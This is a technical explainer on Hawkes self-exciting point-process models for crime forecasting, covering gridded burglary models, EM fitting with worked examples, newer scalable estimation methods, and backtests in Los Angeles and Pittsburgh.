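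The exponential is also easier to compute, because the software can store all the extra risk from past crimes at a place as one number. With ω at 0.1, it multiplies that number by 0.905 each day and adds θω for each new crime. This doesn't work with a power law, because the risk from old and new crimes fades at different rates.

### The gridded version

Police patrol areas, not points. Mohler, Short and colleagues (2015), in *Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing*, divided the city into boxes of 150 by 150 metres and gave each box its own intensity:

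$$\lambda_n(t)=\mu_n+\sum_{t_i^n<t}\theta\,\omega\,e^{-\omega(t-t_i^n)}$$

Each box *n* has its own background rate μₙ, and the sum covers only past crimes in that box, at times *t*ᵢⁿ. θ and ω are the same for every box. The result is an expected number of crimes per box per day, while the 2011 intensity is per unit of area. A box gets a high μₙ if it had many crimes over the past year, not counting those the model attributes to triggering (the next section explains how the fitting divides them). If θ is zero, only μₙ remains, and the forecast is a map of long-term hotspots.

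| | Ogata's earthquake model | 2011 burglary model | 2015 gridded model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Space | Continuous | Continuous | Boxes of 150 by 150 m |
| Background rate | Varies by place | Varies by place, and over time for the whole area | One constant per box |
| Size of the event | Larger earthquakes trigger more | No equivalent | No equivalent |
| Decay over time | Power law | Shape estimated from the data | Exponential |
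| Reach of the extra risk | Power law in distance | Shape estimated from the data | Only the box where the crime happened |

Dropping ν(*t*) has little effect on how boxes are ranked. Because ν(*t*) multiplies every background rate by the same factor, it doesn't change the order of boxes with no recent crime. It changes only how much a recent crime counts relative to a high background rate.

The last row of the table matters more, because in the gridded model a burglary raises the risk only in its own box. If the boundary between two boxes runs down the middle of a road, a burglary on one side adds no risk to the house across the street, but it adds the full amount to a house 200 metres away in the opposite corner of the same box.

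Simple geometry gives a rough estimate of how many near repeats this loses. Suppose a burglary is equally likely anywhere in its box and triggers another 50 metres away in a random direction. The second burglary then has a 39 per cent chance of falling in a different box, or 71 per cent if it is 100 metres away. Mohler and colleagues estimated in 2011 that about 63 per cent of triggered burglaries in Los Angeles were at the same house, and so in the same box. If the other 37 per cent were 50 to 100 metres away, the grid would miss between about a seventh and a quarter of all triggered burglaries. The loss would be larger for a crime that rarely recurs at the same address.

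### Crimes as family trees

A self-exciting process can also be described as a set of family trees. Reinhart explains that Hawkes and David Oakes proved the two descriptions equivalent in 1974. Background events occur independently, as a Poisson process with rate μ. Each background event has direct offspring, whose number follows a Poisson distribution with mean θ. These offspring have their own offspring in the same way, until a generation has none.

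θ is the branching ratio. If it is 0.2, a crime has an 82 per cent chance of triggering nothing directly, a 16 per cent chance of triggering one further crime, and about a 2 per cent chance of triggering two or more. A background crime has on average 0.2 children, 0.04 grandchildren and 0.008 great-grandchildren. The average size of the whole cluster, counting the first crime, is

$$1+\theta+\theta^2+\theta^3+\dots=\frac{1}{1-\theta}$$

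or 1.25 crimes when θ is 0.2. The formula holds only if θ is below 1. Above 1, each generation would on average be larger than the one before, and the model would predict crime growing without limit.

The long-run rate of crime in a box is μₙ/(1 − θ), so with θ at 0.2 a box with ten background crimes a year has 12.5 crimes a year in all. The long-run share of crimes that are triggered is θ, here 2.5 out of 12.5. In the 2011 Los Angeles data, 13.1 per cent of burglaries counted as triggered, which implies a branching ratio of about 0.13 and an average cluster of 1.15 burglaries. *Self-exciting point processes with spatial covariates* estimated θ at 0.59 for burglary in Pittsburgh, which implies an average cluster of 2.4 burglaries. The two studies built their backgrounds and kernels differently, so the gap does not show that each burglary triggers more burglaries in Pittsburgh than in Los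 Angeles.

Because triggered crimes can trigger further crimes, risk lasts longer and spreads further than the kernel alone suggests. With an exponential kernel, the expected extra crime from one event and all its descendants decays at a rate of ω(1 − θ) per day, which is 0.08 in the example, compared with 0.1 for the kernel alone. Risk also moves one step with each generation, so near-repeat risk reaches several times further than the 50 to 100 metres of a single step, as Mohler and colleagues noted in 2011. In the gridded model, however, all of an event's descendants stay in the same box as the event.

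The family tree does not identify offenders. A "triggered" burglary is one that the model attributes to an earlier burglary because of where and when it happened, whether or not police have linked the two to the same person. Gaps in the records also affect the tree. Reinhart gives the example of infectious disease, where a case whose source went unrecorded looks like a background case, which lowers the estimated number of infections per case. An unreported burglary would lower the estimate of θ in the same way, since any repeat it triggered would look like a background event.

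### A worked example with two boxes

A numerical example shows how the two terms compare. Suppose θ is 0.2 and ω is 0.1 per day, values that Mohler and colleagues used in 2011 to simulate patterns on scales similar to real crime. Box A has a background rate of 0.0274 crimes a day, or ten a year, and no recent crime. Box B has a background rate of 0.0137, or five a year, and had a crime yesterday.

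A new crime immediately adds θω, which is 0.02 crimes a day. After one day this falls to 0.02 × e^(−0.1), or 0.0181, so the intensity of box B is 0.0137 + 0.0181 = 0.0318. Box B now ranks above box A, although its long-term rate is half that of box A.

| Days since the crime in box B | Intensity of box A | Intensity of box B | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0274 | 0.0337 | B |
| 1 | 0.0274 | 0.0318 | B |
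| 2 | 0.0274 | 0.0301 | B |
| 3 | 0.0274 | 0.0285 | B |
| 4 | 0.0274 | 0.0271 | A |
| 7 | 0.0274 | 0.0236 | A |
| 14 | 0.0274 | 0.0186 | A |

The lines cross 3.8 days after the crime, when the extra risk in box B has fallen to 0.0137, the difference between the two background rates. If a second crime happens in box B on day three, the extra risks from the two crimes add up, and the risk in box B stays higher for another nine days.

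The absolute difference between the boxes is small. In the 24 hours starting one day after the crime, the chance of at least one new crime is 3.0 per cent in box B and 2.7 per cent in box A. A patrol commander who can cover only one of them should choose B, but would need years of such choices to notice the benefit.

With these parameters, one crime adds at most 0.02 a day to a box's intensity, the equivalent of 7.3 crimes a year. A single burglary, however recent, therefore cannot lift a quiet box with one background crime a year above box A. If box A has a crime of its own, its intensity jumps to 0.0474, and box B needs at least two recent crimes to pass it.

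How much the ranking changes from day to day depends on ω as well as θ. If θ stays at 0.2 but the average delay is 50 days instead of ten, a crime adds only 0.004 a day, spread over months, and box B never overtakes box A. If the delay is two days, the crime adds 0.1 a day at first, which puts box B far ahead, but it still loses the lead after four days. The Pittsburgh study estimated an average delay of 47 days and a much higher θ of 0.59. With those values, a single burglary would add about 0.0126 a day and leave box B just behind, even if all the extra risk stayed in one box.

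### Several types of crime

Some crimes are too rare to forecast from their own history. Chicago has many assaults and robberies for every homicide, and a map made from a few weeks of homicides is mostly noise. Mohler (2014), in *Marked point process hotspot maps for homicide and gun crime prediction in Chicago*, included other crimes in the forecast. Statisticians call information attached to a point its mark. In Ogata's model, the mark is the earthquake's magnitude, and in Mohler's it is the type of crime. Hawkes had already described a version of the self-exciting process in 1971 in which several kinds of event excite one another.

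The data were 78,852 violent crimes in Chicago between 2007 and 2012. Homicide was the crime to predict, and robberies, assaults, batteries, sexual assaults and weapons violations served as leading indicators, which are events that tend to come before the one of interest. When all the recorded crimes lie in the past, as they do for a forecast, the intensity of homicide at a place *s* is

$$\lambda(s,t)=\sum_i K_h(d_i)\left[\frac{\alpha_{M_i}}{T}+\theta_{M_i}\,\omega\,e^{-\omega(t-t_i)}\right]$$

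Here *K*ₕ is the Gaussian kernel of an ordinary hotspot map, *d*ᵢ is the distance from *s* to crime *i*, and *T* is the length of the record. For each crime type *M*, the weight α sets how much a crime of that type adds to the permanent background, and the weight θ sets how much it adds for a short time afterwards. This α is unrelated to the α in the earthquake model.

The formula is a kernel density map in which the weight of each crime has a part that lasts and a part that fades. Setting every θ to zero leaves a fixed hotspot map, while setting every α to zero leaves something close to a prospective map. The extra risk spreads over the surrounding streets, unlike in the 2015 grid. With separate bandwidths for the lasting and fading parts, the fitting could settle on several different answers, so Mohler had to use the same bandwidth for both, which makes short-term risk spread exactly as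 far as chronic risk.

For a leading indicator, θ is the expected number of target crimes that follow from one crime of that type. The Pittsburgh study added two indicators to its burglary model and estimated a θ of 0.45 for burglary itself, 0.12 for motor vehicle theft and 0.06 for other theft. One vehicle theft therefore adds about twice as many expected burglaries as one other theft. But other thefts were almost ten times as common as vehicle thefts in Pittsburgh over five years, so in total they would account for about five times as many of the predicted burglaries.

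### Features of the place

In all the crime models so far, the background comes from past crimes. The Pittsburgh study instead calculated it from covariates, which are measured features of each census block:

$$\lambda(s,t)=e^{\beta_0+\beta_1X_1(s)+\beta_2X_2(s)+\dots}+\sum_{t_i<t}g(s-s_i,\,t-t_i)$$

Each *X* is a feature of the block that contains *s*, and each β is its weight. The exponential keeps the background rate positive and makes the features' effects multiply. The weight for the share of owner-occupied homes was −1.14. Since e^(−1.14) is about 0.32, a fully owner-occupied block had about a third of the background burglary rate of an otherwise similar block where everyone rented.

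A background of this kind can provide a sensible rate for a new street with no crime record. It can also show which features are associated with crime, which was the main purpose of the study. Adding four more covariates to a model that had only population density lowered the estimate of θ from 0.76 to 0.59, because the first model had counted some lasting differences between blocks as triggering.

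One of the added covariates was the share of residents who are Black. Its weight of 0.75 means that the background rate in an all-Black block was about twice that in an otherwise similar block with no Black residents. The researchers thought this probably reflected poverty and social status, which the model left out, so the weight has to be interpreted with caution. A patrol forecast that included this term would score streets partly by the race of the people who live there. The 2015 gridded model uses only the type, place and time of reported crimes.

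Covariates let the background rate vary from block to block, but the triggering kernel is the same across the city. A burglary on a street of terraced houses therefore raises the risk by as much, and for as long, as one among detached houses. *Deep spatio-temporal point processes* (2025) reviews newer models that let the effect of an event depend on where and when it happens. Classic models use the same kernel everywhere to keep the calculations manageable and the parameters easy to interpret.

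## Fitting the model by expectation-maximisation

To forecast with the gridded model, an analyst needs values for θ, ω and each box's background rate μₙ. Police records list places and dates but not which burglaries triggered others, so the analyst has to estimate these values indirectly. The usual method is expectation-maximisation (EM), which alternates between estimating which crimes triggered which and re-estimating the parameters from the result.

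### The likelihood

Statisticians often choose parameters by maximum likelihood, which means picking the values that make the recorded data most probable. For a point process, they get that probability by cutting time into very short slices of length d*t*. A slice with a crime in it has probability λ d*t*, and an empty slice has probability 1 − λ d*t*, which is almost exactly e^(−λ d*t*). Multiplying over all the slices and taking the logarithm gives the log-likelihood. For one box watched for *T* days, it is

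$$\ell=\sum_{k}\log\lambda(t_k)-\int_0^T\lambda(t)\,dt$$

The sum is larger when the intensity is high at the times of the crimes. The integral is the total number of crimes the model expects, and subtracting it stops the fit from raising the intensity everywhere. For a constant rate the formula becomes *N* log λ − λ*T*, where *N* is the number of crimes. This is largest at λ = *N*/*T*, the average number of crimes per day.

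With triggering there is no such shortcut, because each λ(*t*ₖ) is a background rate plus a contribution from every earlier crime, and the logarithm of a sum does not separate into simpler pieces. Software can still search for the maximum numerically from a starting guess, but the search often fails. Veen and Schoenberg (2006), in *Estimation of Space-time Branching Process Models in Seismology using an EM-type Algorithm*, simulated 638 earthquakes with known parameters and tried to recover those parameters with Newton-Raphson, a standard method that follows the slope and curvature of the function. They ran it from eight starting points, changing only the two parameters that control the number of aftershocks. Two runs ended near the true values and two did not converge. The other four left the constant *K*₀ at its starting value, a third away from the true value.

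Veen and Schoenberg found that the ETAS log-likelihood was nearly flat in some directions. They could raise one parameter to more than four times its best value, double another to compensate, and lose almost nothing in fit. The same problem arises with crime data, because a model with slightly more background and slightly less triggering can fit the same records almost equally well.

In models with continuous space, the integral is harder to compute because it runs over the city as well as over time, and a city's boundary is rarely a convenient shape. Reinhart describes a common approximation that integrates over the whole plane instead, which slightly overstates the expected number of crimes. The gridded model avoids the problem because each crime raises the risk only in its own box.

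### The hidden parents

Veen and Schoenberg treated the fit as a missing-data problem. Each event has a hidden label, which is 0 for a background event and otherwise the number of the event that triggered it. If the labels were known, each event's term in the log-likelihood would be the logarithm of its source's contribution alone.

For the gridded model, suppose the labels show *B*ₙ background crimes in box *n* and *L* triggered crimes in the whole city. Let *N* be the number of all crimes in the city, and *D* the sum of the delays between each triggered crime and its parent. The log-likelihood with the labels included, called the complete-data log-likelihood, is then

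$$\ell_c=\sum_n\left(B_n\log\mu_n-\mu_nT\right)+\left(L\log\theta-N\theta\right)+\left(L\log\omega-\omega D\right)$$

No parameter appears in more than one bracket, so the analyst can maximise each bracket separately. Setting the slopes to zero gives

$$\mu_n=\frac{B_n}{T},\qquad \theta=\frac{L}{N},\qquad \omega=\frac{L}{D}$$

The background rate is background crimes per day, θ is the number of triggered crimes per crime, and 1/ω is the average delay. Anyone with the labels could work these out on paper. (The term *N*θ assumes that every triggered crime has happened by the end of the record, which is not quite true.)

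The earthquake version splits in the same way, into background counts for each region, numbers of aftershocks, and their delays and distances. The power-law kernels have no closed-form estimates, so Veen and Schoenberg solved each piece with a small numerical search, which is far easier than searching over all seven parameters at once.

### The two steps

The labels are not in any database, so EM replaces them with probabilities. In the E-step (E for expectation), the analyst takes the current parameters and calculates how likely each earlier crime in the box is to have triggered crime *j*, and how likely *j* is to be background:

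$$p_{ij}=\frac{\theta\,\omega\,e^{-\omega(t_j-t_i)}}{\lambda_n(t_j)},\qquad p_{0j}=\frac{\mu_n}{\lambda_n(t_j)}$$

Both probabilities are shares of the total intensity at the moment of the crime. If the background supplied 0.02 of a total intensity of 0.05, the crime has a 40 per cent chance of being a background event. For each crime, the probabilities add up to one.

In the M-step (M for maximisation), the analyst puts these probabilities into the paper-and-pencil formulas in place of the counts:

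$$\mu_n=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{j\in n}p_{0j},\qquad \theta=\frac{\sum p_{ij}}{N},\qquad \omega=\frac{\sum p_{ij}}{\sum p_{ij}\,(t_j-t_i)}$$

The sums for θ and ω run over all pairs of crimes in the same box, across all boxes. The new parameters go into another E-step, and the cycle repeats until they stop changing.

In their 2015 paper, Mohler and colleagues printed this M-step with one pooled μ, summing the background probabilities from every box and dividing by *T*. But their text and E-step use a separate rate for each box, so the sum has to cover one box at a time, as it does here. The pooled formula would give every box the background rate of the whole city. Only recent crimes would then distinguish one box from another, and long-term hotspots would disappear from the ranking.

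Arthur Dempster, Nan Laird and Donald Rubin set out EM as a general method in 1977 and showed that a round never lowers the likelihood of the observed data. Veen and Schoenberg ran their version from the eight starting points where Newton-Raphson had failed, and all eight runs ended close to the true values. They also simulated ten more earthquake catalogues and fitted each from 100 random starting points, ranging from one-fifth to five times the true values. The starting point changed the final estimates by less than 0.5 per cent of the true value.

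EM's advantage is less clear in their other comparison. Over 100 simulated catalogues, EM overestimated the time constant *c* by 1.9 per cent on average, and direct maximisation by 8.6 per cent. But with either method, estimates of *c* from single catalogues typically varied by more than a quarter of the true value, so a seismologist with one catalogue would hardly notice the difference in bias. The practical advantage of EM is that it reliably reaches an answer without supervision.

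### One round by hand

Suppose a single box has crimes on days 10, 12 and 60 of a 100-day record, and the starting values are μ = 0.02 per day, θ = 0.3 and ω = 0.1. Each new crime then immediately adds θω = 0.03 to the intensity. By day 12, the contribution of the day-10 crime has fallen to 0.03 × e^(−0.2), or 0.0246.

| Crime | From background | From day 10 | From day 12 | Total intensity | Probability background | Probability triggered |
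|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day 10 | 0.0200 | – | – | 0.0200 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Day 12 | 0.0200 | 0.0246 | – | 0.0446 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| Day 60 | 0.0200 | 0.0002 | 0.0002 | 0.0204 | 0.98 | 0.02 |

The crime on day 12 has a 0.55 probability of having been triggered by the one on day 10. The crime on day 60 is almost certainly background, since both earlier crimes happened at least 48 days before it.

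The M-step uses these probabilities to update the parameters. The background probabilities total 2.43, so μ becomes 2.43/100 = 0.0243. The triggered probabilities total 0.573, so θ becomes 0.573/3 = 0.191. The delays, weighted by probability, total 2.18 days, so ω becomes 0.573/2.18 = 0.263, which means an average delay of 3.8 days instead of ten. The new parameters make the three crime dates about 1.6 times as probable as the starting values did.

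The second round shortens the delay again, giving ω = 0.50, and the estimates settle at μ = 0.0239, θ = 0.203 and ω = 0.50. The average delay is now two days, the same as the gap between the crimes on days 10 and 12, because the estimate depends on the only close pair in the record. The fit is also barely better than a model without triggering. A constant rate of 0.03 crimes a day makes the three dates only about 23 per cent less probable, with two fewer parameters. The 2015 model shares θ and ω across all boxes, so the close pairs from every box determine them together.

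The starting values must be above zero. If θ starts at zero, every triggering probability is zero, so the M-step returns θ = 0 and the fitted model remains a plain Poisson model.

### Stochastic declustering and the 2011 burglary fit

In 2002, Jiancang Zhuang, Yosihiko Ogata and David Vere-Jones used the probabilities from the E-step for stochastic declustering, which assigns each event a probability of being background or triggered and fits the model from those probabilities. Reinhart explains that a seismologist can then use random numbers to keep or delete each earthquake according to its probability of being background, leaving a catalogue of background events. Each run gives a slightly different catalogue, so features that persist across many runs are more reliable.

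Declustering can change a map a great deal. Veen and Schoenberg fitted their model to 6,796 earthquakes in southern California between 1984 and 2004. The Mojave region had about nine times as many earthquakes per unit of area as the region around the Garlock fault, because two large earthquakes there had long aftershock sequences, but its estimated background rate was lower. For crime, Mohler and colleagues suggested in 2011 that a similar split could help police distinguish neighbourhoods where burglary is always high from those with a temporary spate.

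In that paper they wanted to find the shape of the triggering kernel without assuming a formula. David Marsan and Olivier Lengliné had done this for earthquakes in 2008 by estimating the kernel as a set of steps, with one value for each interval of time and distance. With burglary data, many of those intervals would have held only a tiny fraction of an event. KDE would have given a smooth curve, but there were too many possible parent-and-offspring pairs to use it, since the 5,376 burglaries from the San Fernando Valley in Los Angeles make 14.4 million pairs.

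Mohler and colleagues got round this by sampling. They repeated three steps:

1. For each burglary, draw one source at random according to the current probabilities. The burglary becomes either a background event or the offspring of one particular earlier burglary.
2. Apply KDE to the sampled background events to estimate the background in space and in time, and to the sampled delays and distances between parents and offspring to estimate the kernel.
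3. Recalculate all the probabilities from these estimates.

Each burglary now supplies one data point, so KDE has 5,376 points to smooth instead of millions. No fixed bandwidth would suit every round, because the numbers of background and triggered events keep changing. The model therefore uses variable bandwidths, based on the distance to the 15th nearest neighbour for the map and the triggering kernel, and to the 100th nearest for the changes over time.

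They ran 75 rounds. The estimates changed quickly for about ten rounds and then fluctuated, because the random draws add noise that more rounds cannot remove. In the last round, 706 burglaries (13.1 per cent) were classed as triggered, about 63 per cent of them at the same house as their parent and the rest typically 50 to 100 metres away. Another draw from the same probabilities would typically change the 13.1 per cent by half a percentage point or less.

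To check the method, Mohler and colleagues simulated a self-exciting process with known parameters five times, with about 4,000 background events each time, and fitted the model to each simulation in the same way.

| Quantity | True value | Average of five fits | Range | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Branching ratio θ | 0.200 | 0.202 | 0.197–0.210 | +1% |
| Background rate | 5.71 | 5.70 | 5.62–5.78 | −0.1% |
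| Average delay 1/ω | 10.0 | 11.9 | 11.1–13.3 | +19% |
| Spread of offspring, *x* direction | 0.010 | 0.015 | 0.014–0.018 | +53% |
| Spread of offspring, *y* direction | 0.100 | 0.135 | 0.130–0.143 | +35% |

In all five runs, the method recovered the amount of triggering almost exactly but overestimated how long the extra risk lasts and how far it reaches. This is probably because it sometimes pairs unrelated events that happen to be close, and such pairs tend to be further apart than pairs in which one event triggered the other. If the same thing happened in Los Angeles, the real extra risk fades sooner and reaches less far than in the fitted kernel.

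The simulated data were also easier to fit than data from a real city. Their background risk had a single smooth peak, while in a city the risk may drop abruptly where houses give way to warehouses. The researchers also discarded the first and last 2,000 simulated points, so they did not test how the method performs at the beginning and end of a record. The 13.1 per cent is therefore reliable only if burglary's background is as smooth as the method assumes.

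### Where the fit can fail

EM is guaranteed to reach only a local maximum of the likelihood, which may not be the highest one, as Ko, Zhang and Holbrook (2026) point out in *Scaling Hawkes Processes*, a review of ways to fit self-exciting models (which many statisticians call Hawkes processes). The standard precaution is to start from several places and compare the final likelihoods. Veen and Schoenberg got the same answer from all their starting points, but their earthquakes had magnitudes, which carry information about which event triggered which, and burglaries have nothing comparable.

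Small data sets are a more common problem. In numerical tests, Mohler and colleagues found that the 2011 method needs about 1,000 events or more to settle on the right curves, and a study area several times wider than the reach of the kernel. The gridded model needs less data to estimate θ and ω because it assumes an exponential shape, but it still has to estimate a separate background rate for each box. A box that averages five background crimes a year will often record three or seven by chance, which makes its fitted rate too low or too high. A box with no recorded crime gets a background rate of exactly zero, so a burglary there is impossible under the model. These zeros hardly matter when police flag only the 20 highest boxes, but they make the likelihood useless for judging the model on new data.

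The end of the record causes a different error, an underestimate of θ. A burglary on the last day has had no time to trigger others, yet the M-step still counts it in *N*. With a one-year record, about 3 per cent of triggered crimes fall after the end if the average delay is ten days, and 13 per cent if it is 47 days, as estimated for Pittsburgh. An analyst can correct for this by dividing by the sum of 1 − e^(−ω(T−tᵢ)) over all crimes instead of by *N*. In the worked example, the correction raises θ only from 0.191 to 0.192. At the start of the record, the offspring of earlier, unrecorded crimes look like background events. Reinhart notes that the same happens at the edges of the map in models with continuous space.

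How finely the background can vary matters as much as any of these. If a model lets the background change from house to house, it can attribute every repeat burglary to permanent features of the house. If the background is too coarse, lasting differences count as triggering, as some did in the simpler Pittsburgh model. The likelihood on the data used to fit the model cannot settle the choice, because a flexible enough background always raises it. Reinhart describes a remedy by Marcello Chiodi and Giada Adelfio, who choose the background smoothing that best predicts each event from the earlier ones.

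EM estimates each parameter without giving a margin of error. An analyst can get one by simulating perhaps 1,000 new data sets from the fitted model, refitting the model to each, and taking the range that covers the middle 95 per cent of the estimates. The refitting multiplies the computing time by 1,000. The range reflects only random error, so it does not reveal whether the kernel has the wrong shape or how many crimes are missing from police records because they went unreported.

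### Faster fits and replacements for EM

The E-step compares every event with every earlier one, so ten times as many crimes take about 100 times as long. Ko and colleagues cite Mohler's 2014 model of Chicago homicides, which took about 200 rounds and an hour on a laptop for three years of violent crime. The gridded model needs much less computation because it compares only crimes in the same box. If 10,000 crimes fall evenly into 2,000 boxes, each box has five crimes and ten pairs, for a total of 20,000 pairs instead of about 50 million.

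Ko and colleagues still compared every pair of events, but used more hardware. They fitted a model to 412,376 acts of gun violence in the United States between 2014 and 2024, which form about 85 billion pairs. They replaced EM with a Bayesian method that gives a range of plausible values for each parameter. The fit took less than ten hours on 32 graphics processors (GPUs).

The fit was fast, but its estimates were implausible. The branching ratio was 1.15, which means that gun violence would grow without limit, and the average delay between an act and the acts it triggered was almost a year and a half. The model used the same background rate everywhere in the country, so triggering was the only way it could account for the difference between a city and a desert. This probably explains both estimates. Ko and colleagues say they cannot fully trust the estimates without comparing other models,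 and they call the very narrow range around 1.15 "distressing".

Raza and Smith (2026), in *Massively Parallel Exact Inference for Hawkes Processes*, reduced the amount of work itself. An exponential kernel allows a running total that is updated with one multiplication and one addition per crime. Two updates in a row are equivalent to a single update with a different factor and a different increase. Thousands of processors can therefore combine neighbouring updates in pairs, then combine the pairs, and so on, instead of going through the crimes in order.

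They used this to maximise the likelihood directly, by following its slope, without the hidden labels. Their data were 7.8 million crimes that Chicago police had recorded since 2001. One pass through the data took about a second on a single GPU, so the full fit of 1,000 passes took about 17 minutes. The model combined three exponential decays, which allows a quick peak and a slower tail. However, it located crimes only by police district, and each of the 22 districts is far too large to serve as a patrol box.

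Using smaller areas would also require much more data, because the model estimates how strongly each area affects every other. In Raza and Smith's simulations with a million events, the error in these estimates was 4 per cent with 250 areas and 63 per cent with 1,000. The 2015 gridded model avoids this problem only by assuming that boxes do not affect one another.

Another approach estimates uncertainty without assuming a kernel shape. Liu, Miscouridou and Sulem (2026), in *Flexible and Scalable Bayesian Modelling Of Spatio-Temporal Hawkes Processes*, estimate both the background and the kernel as smooth curves with uncertainty bands. To reduce computation, they assume that the extra risk stops beyond a fixed delay and distance, so each event is compared only with recent events nearby. In simulations with a constant background and an exponential kernel, a simpler model that assumed those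 shapes was more accurate. Their method was the most accurate when the extra risk first rose and then fell. It therefore suits the early peak in the Los Angeles burglary kernel, but a cut-off short enough to save much computation would lose the kernel's long plateau.

Police data often record only counts, or times that are uncertain by several hours. Uda and Koyama (2026), in *Spatio-temporal coarse-grained Hawkes processes*, fit the model to the number of events in each area and period. Simpler methods for counts let crimes in one period raise the risk only in later periods, so they miss offspring that arrive in the same period as the parent. With an average delay of ten days, they miss about 5 per cent of offspring if the counts are daily and 28 per cent if they are weekly. Uda and Koyama add a term for these offspring and choose the parameters by matching the averages and correlations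 of the counts, which avoids the hidden labels and the comparison of all pairs. They tested the method on earthquakes, not on crime.

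## Tests on past crime data: what self-excitation adds

A self-exciting model needs more data and computing than a hotspot map, so it is worth using only if it ranks places better. Researchers usually test this on past records. They forecast from the crimes up to a certain day, score the forecast against the crimes police recorded next, then move forward a day and repeat.

### The 2011 burglary contest

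Mohler and colleagues ran such a test in 2011 on their burglary data from the San Fernando Valley. They divided the 18 by 18 kilometre area into 8,100 cells, each 200 metres wide. For every day of 2005, they ranked the cells using the burglaries since the start of 2004 and counted how many of the next day's burglaries fell in the top cells. They compared the self-exciting model with one other method, the prospective hotspot map of Bowers and colleagues, which scores each cell by the recent burglaries near it.

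With 10 per cent of the cells flagged, the self-exciting model caught 660 of the year's 2,627 burglaries, a hit rate of 25 per cent and a PAI of 2.5. The prospective map caught 547, a hit rate of 21 per cent and a PAI of 2.1. The gap of 113 burglaries is unlikely to be luck, since chance alone would typically produce a gap of 35 or fewer. The self-exciting model caught about one more burglary every three days across a flagged area of 32 square kilometres. Even so, only about one of its flagged cells in 450 had a burglary on a given day.

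The prospective map had used its original limits of 400 metres and eight weeks. Mohler and colleagues then repeated the comparison with the settings that predicted the most burglaries in 2005. For the map, the best limits were 200 metres and 39 weeks. For the self-exciting model, they adjusted only the background bandwidth, because refitting the triggering kernel took too long. A bandwidth of 130 metres did better than the 300 metres chosen by cross-validation.

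The self-exciting model outperformed the map at every flagged share in both rounds. With the map's original settings, the gap was smallest when few cells were flagged, where a burglary last week matters most. With the tuned settings, the gap was smallest when many cells were flagged, because a map with a 39-week memory is close to a simple long-run count.

That tuning result suggests that much of the gain came from the background rate. Bowers and colleagues designed their map to catch bursts of burglary, yet it worked best when the weight given to past crimes decayed slowly. For robbery and car theft, where near repeats matter less, Mohler and colleagues expected a simple Poisson model, in effect a map of long-run rates, to beat a prospective map.

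The contest results don't show how much triggering added, because nobody entered the model's background on its own, as an ordinary kernel density map of all past burglaries with a 130-metre bandwidth. If that map had caught 640 burglaries, triggering would have added 20 a year to the total caught, and if it had caught 560, triggering would have added 100.

The estimated amount of triggering also leaves open whether triggering accounts for all of the gap between the two methods or almost none of it. The model classed 13.1 per cent of burglaries as triggered, which would be about 344 of those in 2005. A long-run map would predict some of these anyway, because they tend to happen where burglary is common. If it predicted a quarter of them, correctly predicting all the rest would add 258 burglaries, more than twice the gap.

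### Lasting risk that looks like contagion

Even the 13.1 per cent may be too high, because a model can count a lasting difference between places as triggering. In *Self-exciting point processes with spatial covariates*, Alex Reinhart and Joel Greenhouse explain why this is hard to avoid. Suppose a bar attracts robbers to its street in May and again in June, and some of the June robberies also follow from those in May. An analyst who leaves out the bar will attribute all the extra robberies in June to those in May, while one who leaves out triggering will attribute them all to the bar.

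Reinhart and Greenhouse demonstrated both errors on simulated crimes. In one simulation, a central square attracted crime and the ring around it did not, but crimes in the square triggered others nearby, some of them in the ring. In an ordinary regression of crime counts on the two areas, the ring also appeared to attract crime. This false effect grew as the simulated triggering became stronger.

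They also simulated crimes that depended on two features of the place, and fitted a self-exciting model with one of the features missing. Over 100 simulations, the estimate of θ exceeded the true value by 0.18 on average, and the estimated average delay between a crime and its offspring was 70 per cent too long. The two features were unrelated, and in an ordinary regression, leaving out an unrelated feature does not bias the estimate for the other one. But when a feature is missing from a self-exciting model, the model can fit repeated crimes in the same area only with more triggering that lasts longer.

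The edge of the map has the opposite effect, because crimes triggered outside it go uncounted. In another set of 50 simulations, where θ was really 0.5, the average estimate was 0.34. Leaving a strip along the edge and the last 30 days out of the average raised it to 0.47. An estimate of θ from a real city can contain both errors, and an analyst has no simple way to tell which is larger.

In Pittsburgh, Reinhart and Greenhouse fitted three versions of their model to one year of data, containing 2,892 burglaries.

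| What the model includes | θ for burglary | Average delay | Spatial bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population density | 0.76 | 52 days | 157 m |
| Four more features of the census block | 0.59 | 47 days | 143 m |
| The same features, plus vehicle thefts and other thefts as leading indicators | 0.45 | 41 days | 123 m |

Each addition improved the fit and reduced the estimated amount of triggering, as well as the time and distance over which it acted, as the simulations suggested. Nothing suggests that the decline would stop at 0.45. Reinhart and Greenhouse also compared the expected and actual numbers of burglaries over the year. The mismatch resembled the one in their simulations with a missing feature, where the model predicted too few crimes early in the record and too many later. They concluded that their estimates of θ might still be too high.

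The confidence intervals do not reflect this. The 95 per cent interval for θ was 0.72 to 0.81 in the first model and 0.54 to 0.64 in the second, with no overlap. Even in simulated data, where the model was correct, the 95 per cent interval contained the true value of θ only 63 per cent of the time, which Reinhart and Greenhouse attributed partly to the edges of the map.

The Pittsburgh figures are also hard to accept as contagion because the model could only attribute a triggered burglary to an earlier one on a different block. The police released only the block of each crime, so all burglaries on a block had the same coordinates. The model did not allow a crime to trigger another at exactly the same point, because the fitted bandwidth could otherwise have shrunk to zero. In Los Angeles, by contrast, most triggered burglaries were at the same house as the burglary that triggered them. It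 is more plausible that Pittsburgh's neighbourhoods differ in ways the model left out than that burglaries on other blocks triggered over half of the city's burglaries.

The Los Angeles estimate has a similar weakness. Its background was a smooth map based on groups of neighbouring burglaries, so it could not give one house a much higher rate than the house next door. If a house with a hidden back door was burgled twice, a year apart, the model could attribute the second burglary only to triggering or chance. This may be why the fitted kernel stayed flat for several hundred days, since permanently higher risk at some houses would produce the same pattern.

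Mistaking a street's lasting risk for triggering does less harm when the model is used to rank streets. A recent burglary is evidence that a street is risky, whether because the burglar may return or because the street was always risky, and the model raises its score in both cases. The gridded model also gives every box its own background rate, which accounts for most lasting differences. It can still mistake a temporary change for triggering, such as the higher risk during a summer when many residents are away.

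### Gunfire in Washington

Criminologists have long described gun violence as contagious, and some prevention programmes try to interrupt chains of retaliation. Loeffler and Flaxman (2016), in *Is Gun Violence Contagious?*, tested the idea with data from microphones in Washington, D.C., that locate gunfire by when the sound reaches each one. In 2011 the microphones covered only part of the city but registered 6,668 incidents of gunfire, while the police recorded 577 assaults with firearms.

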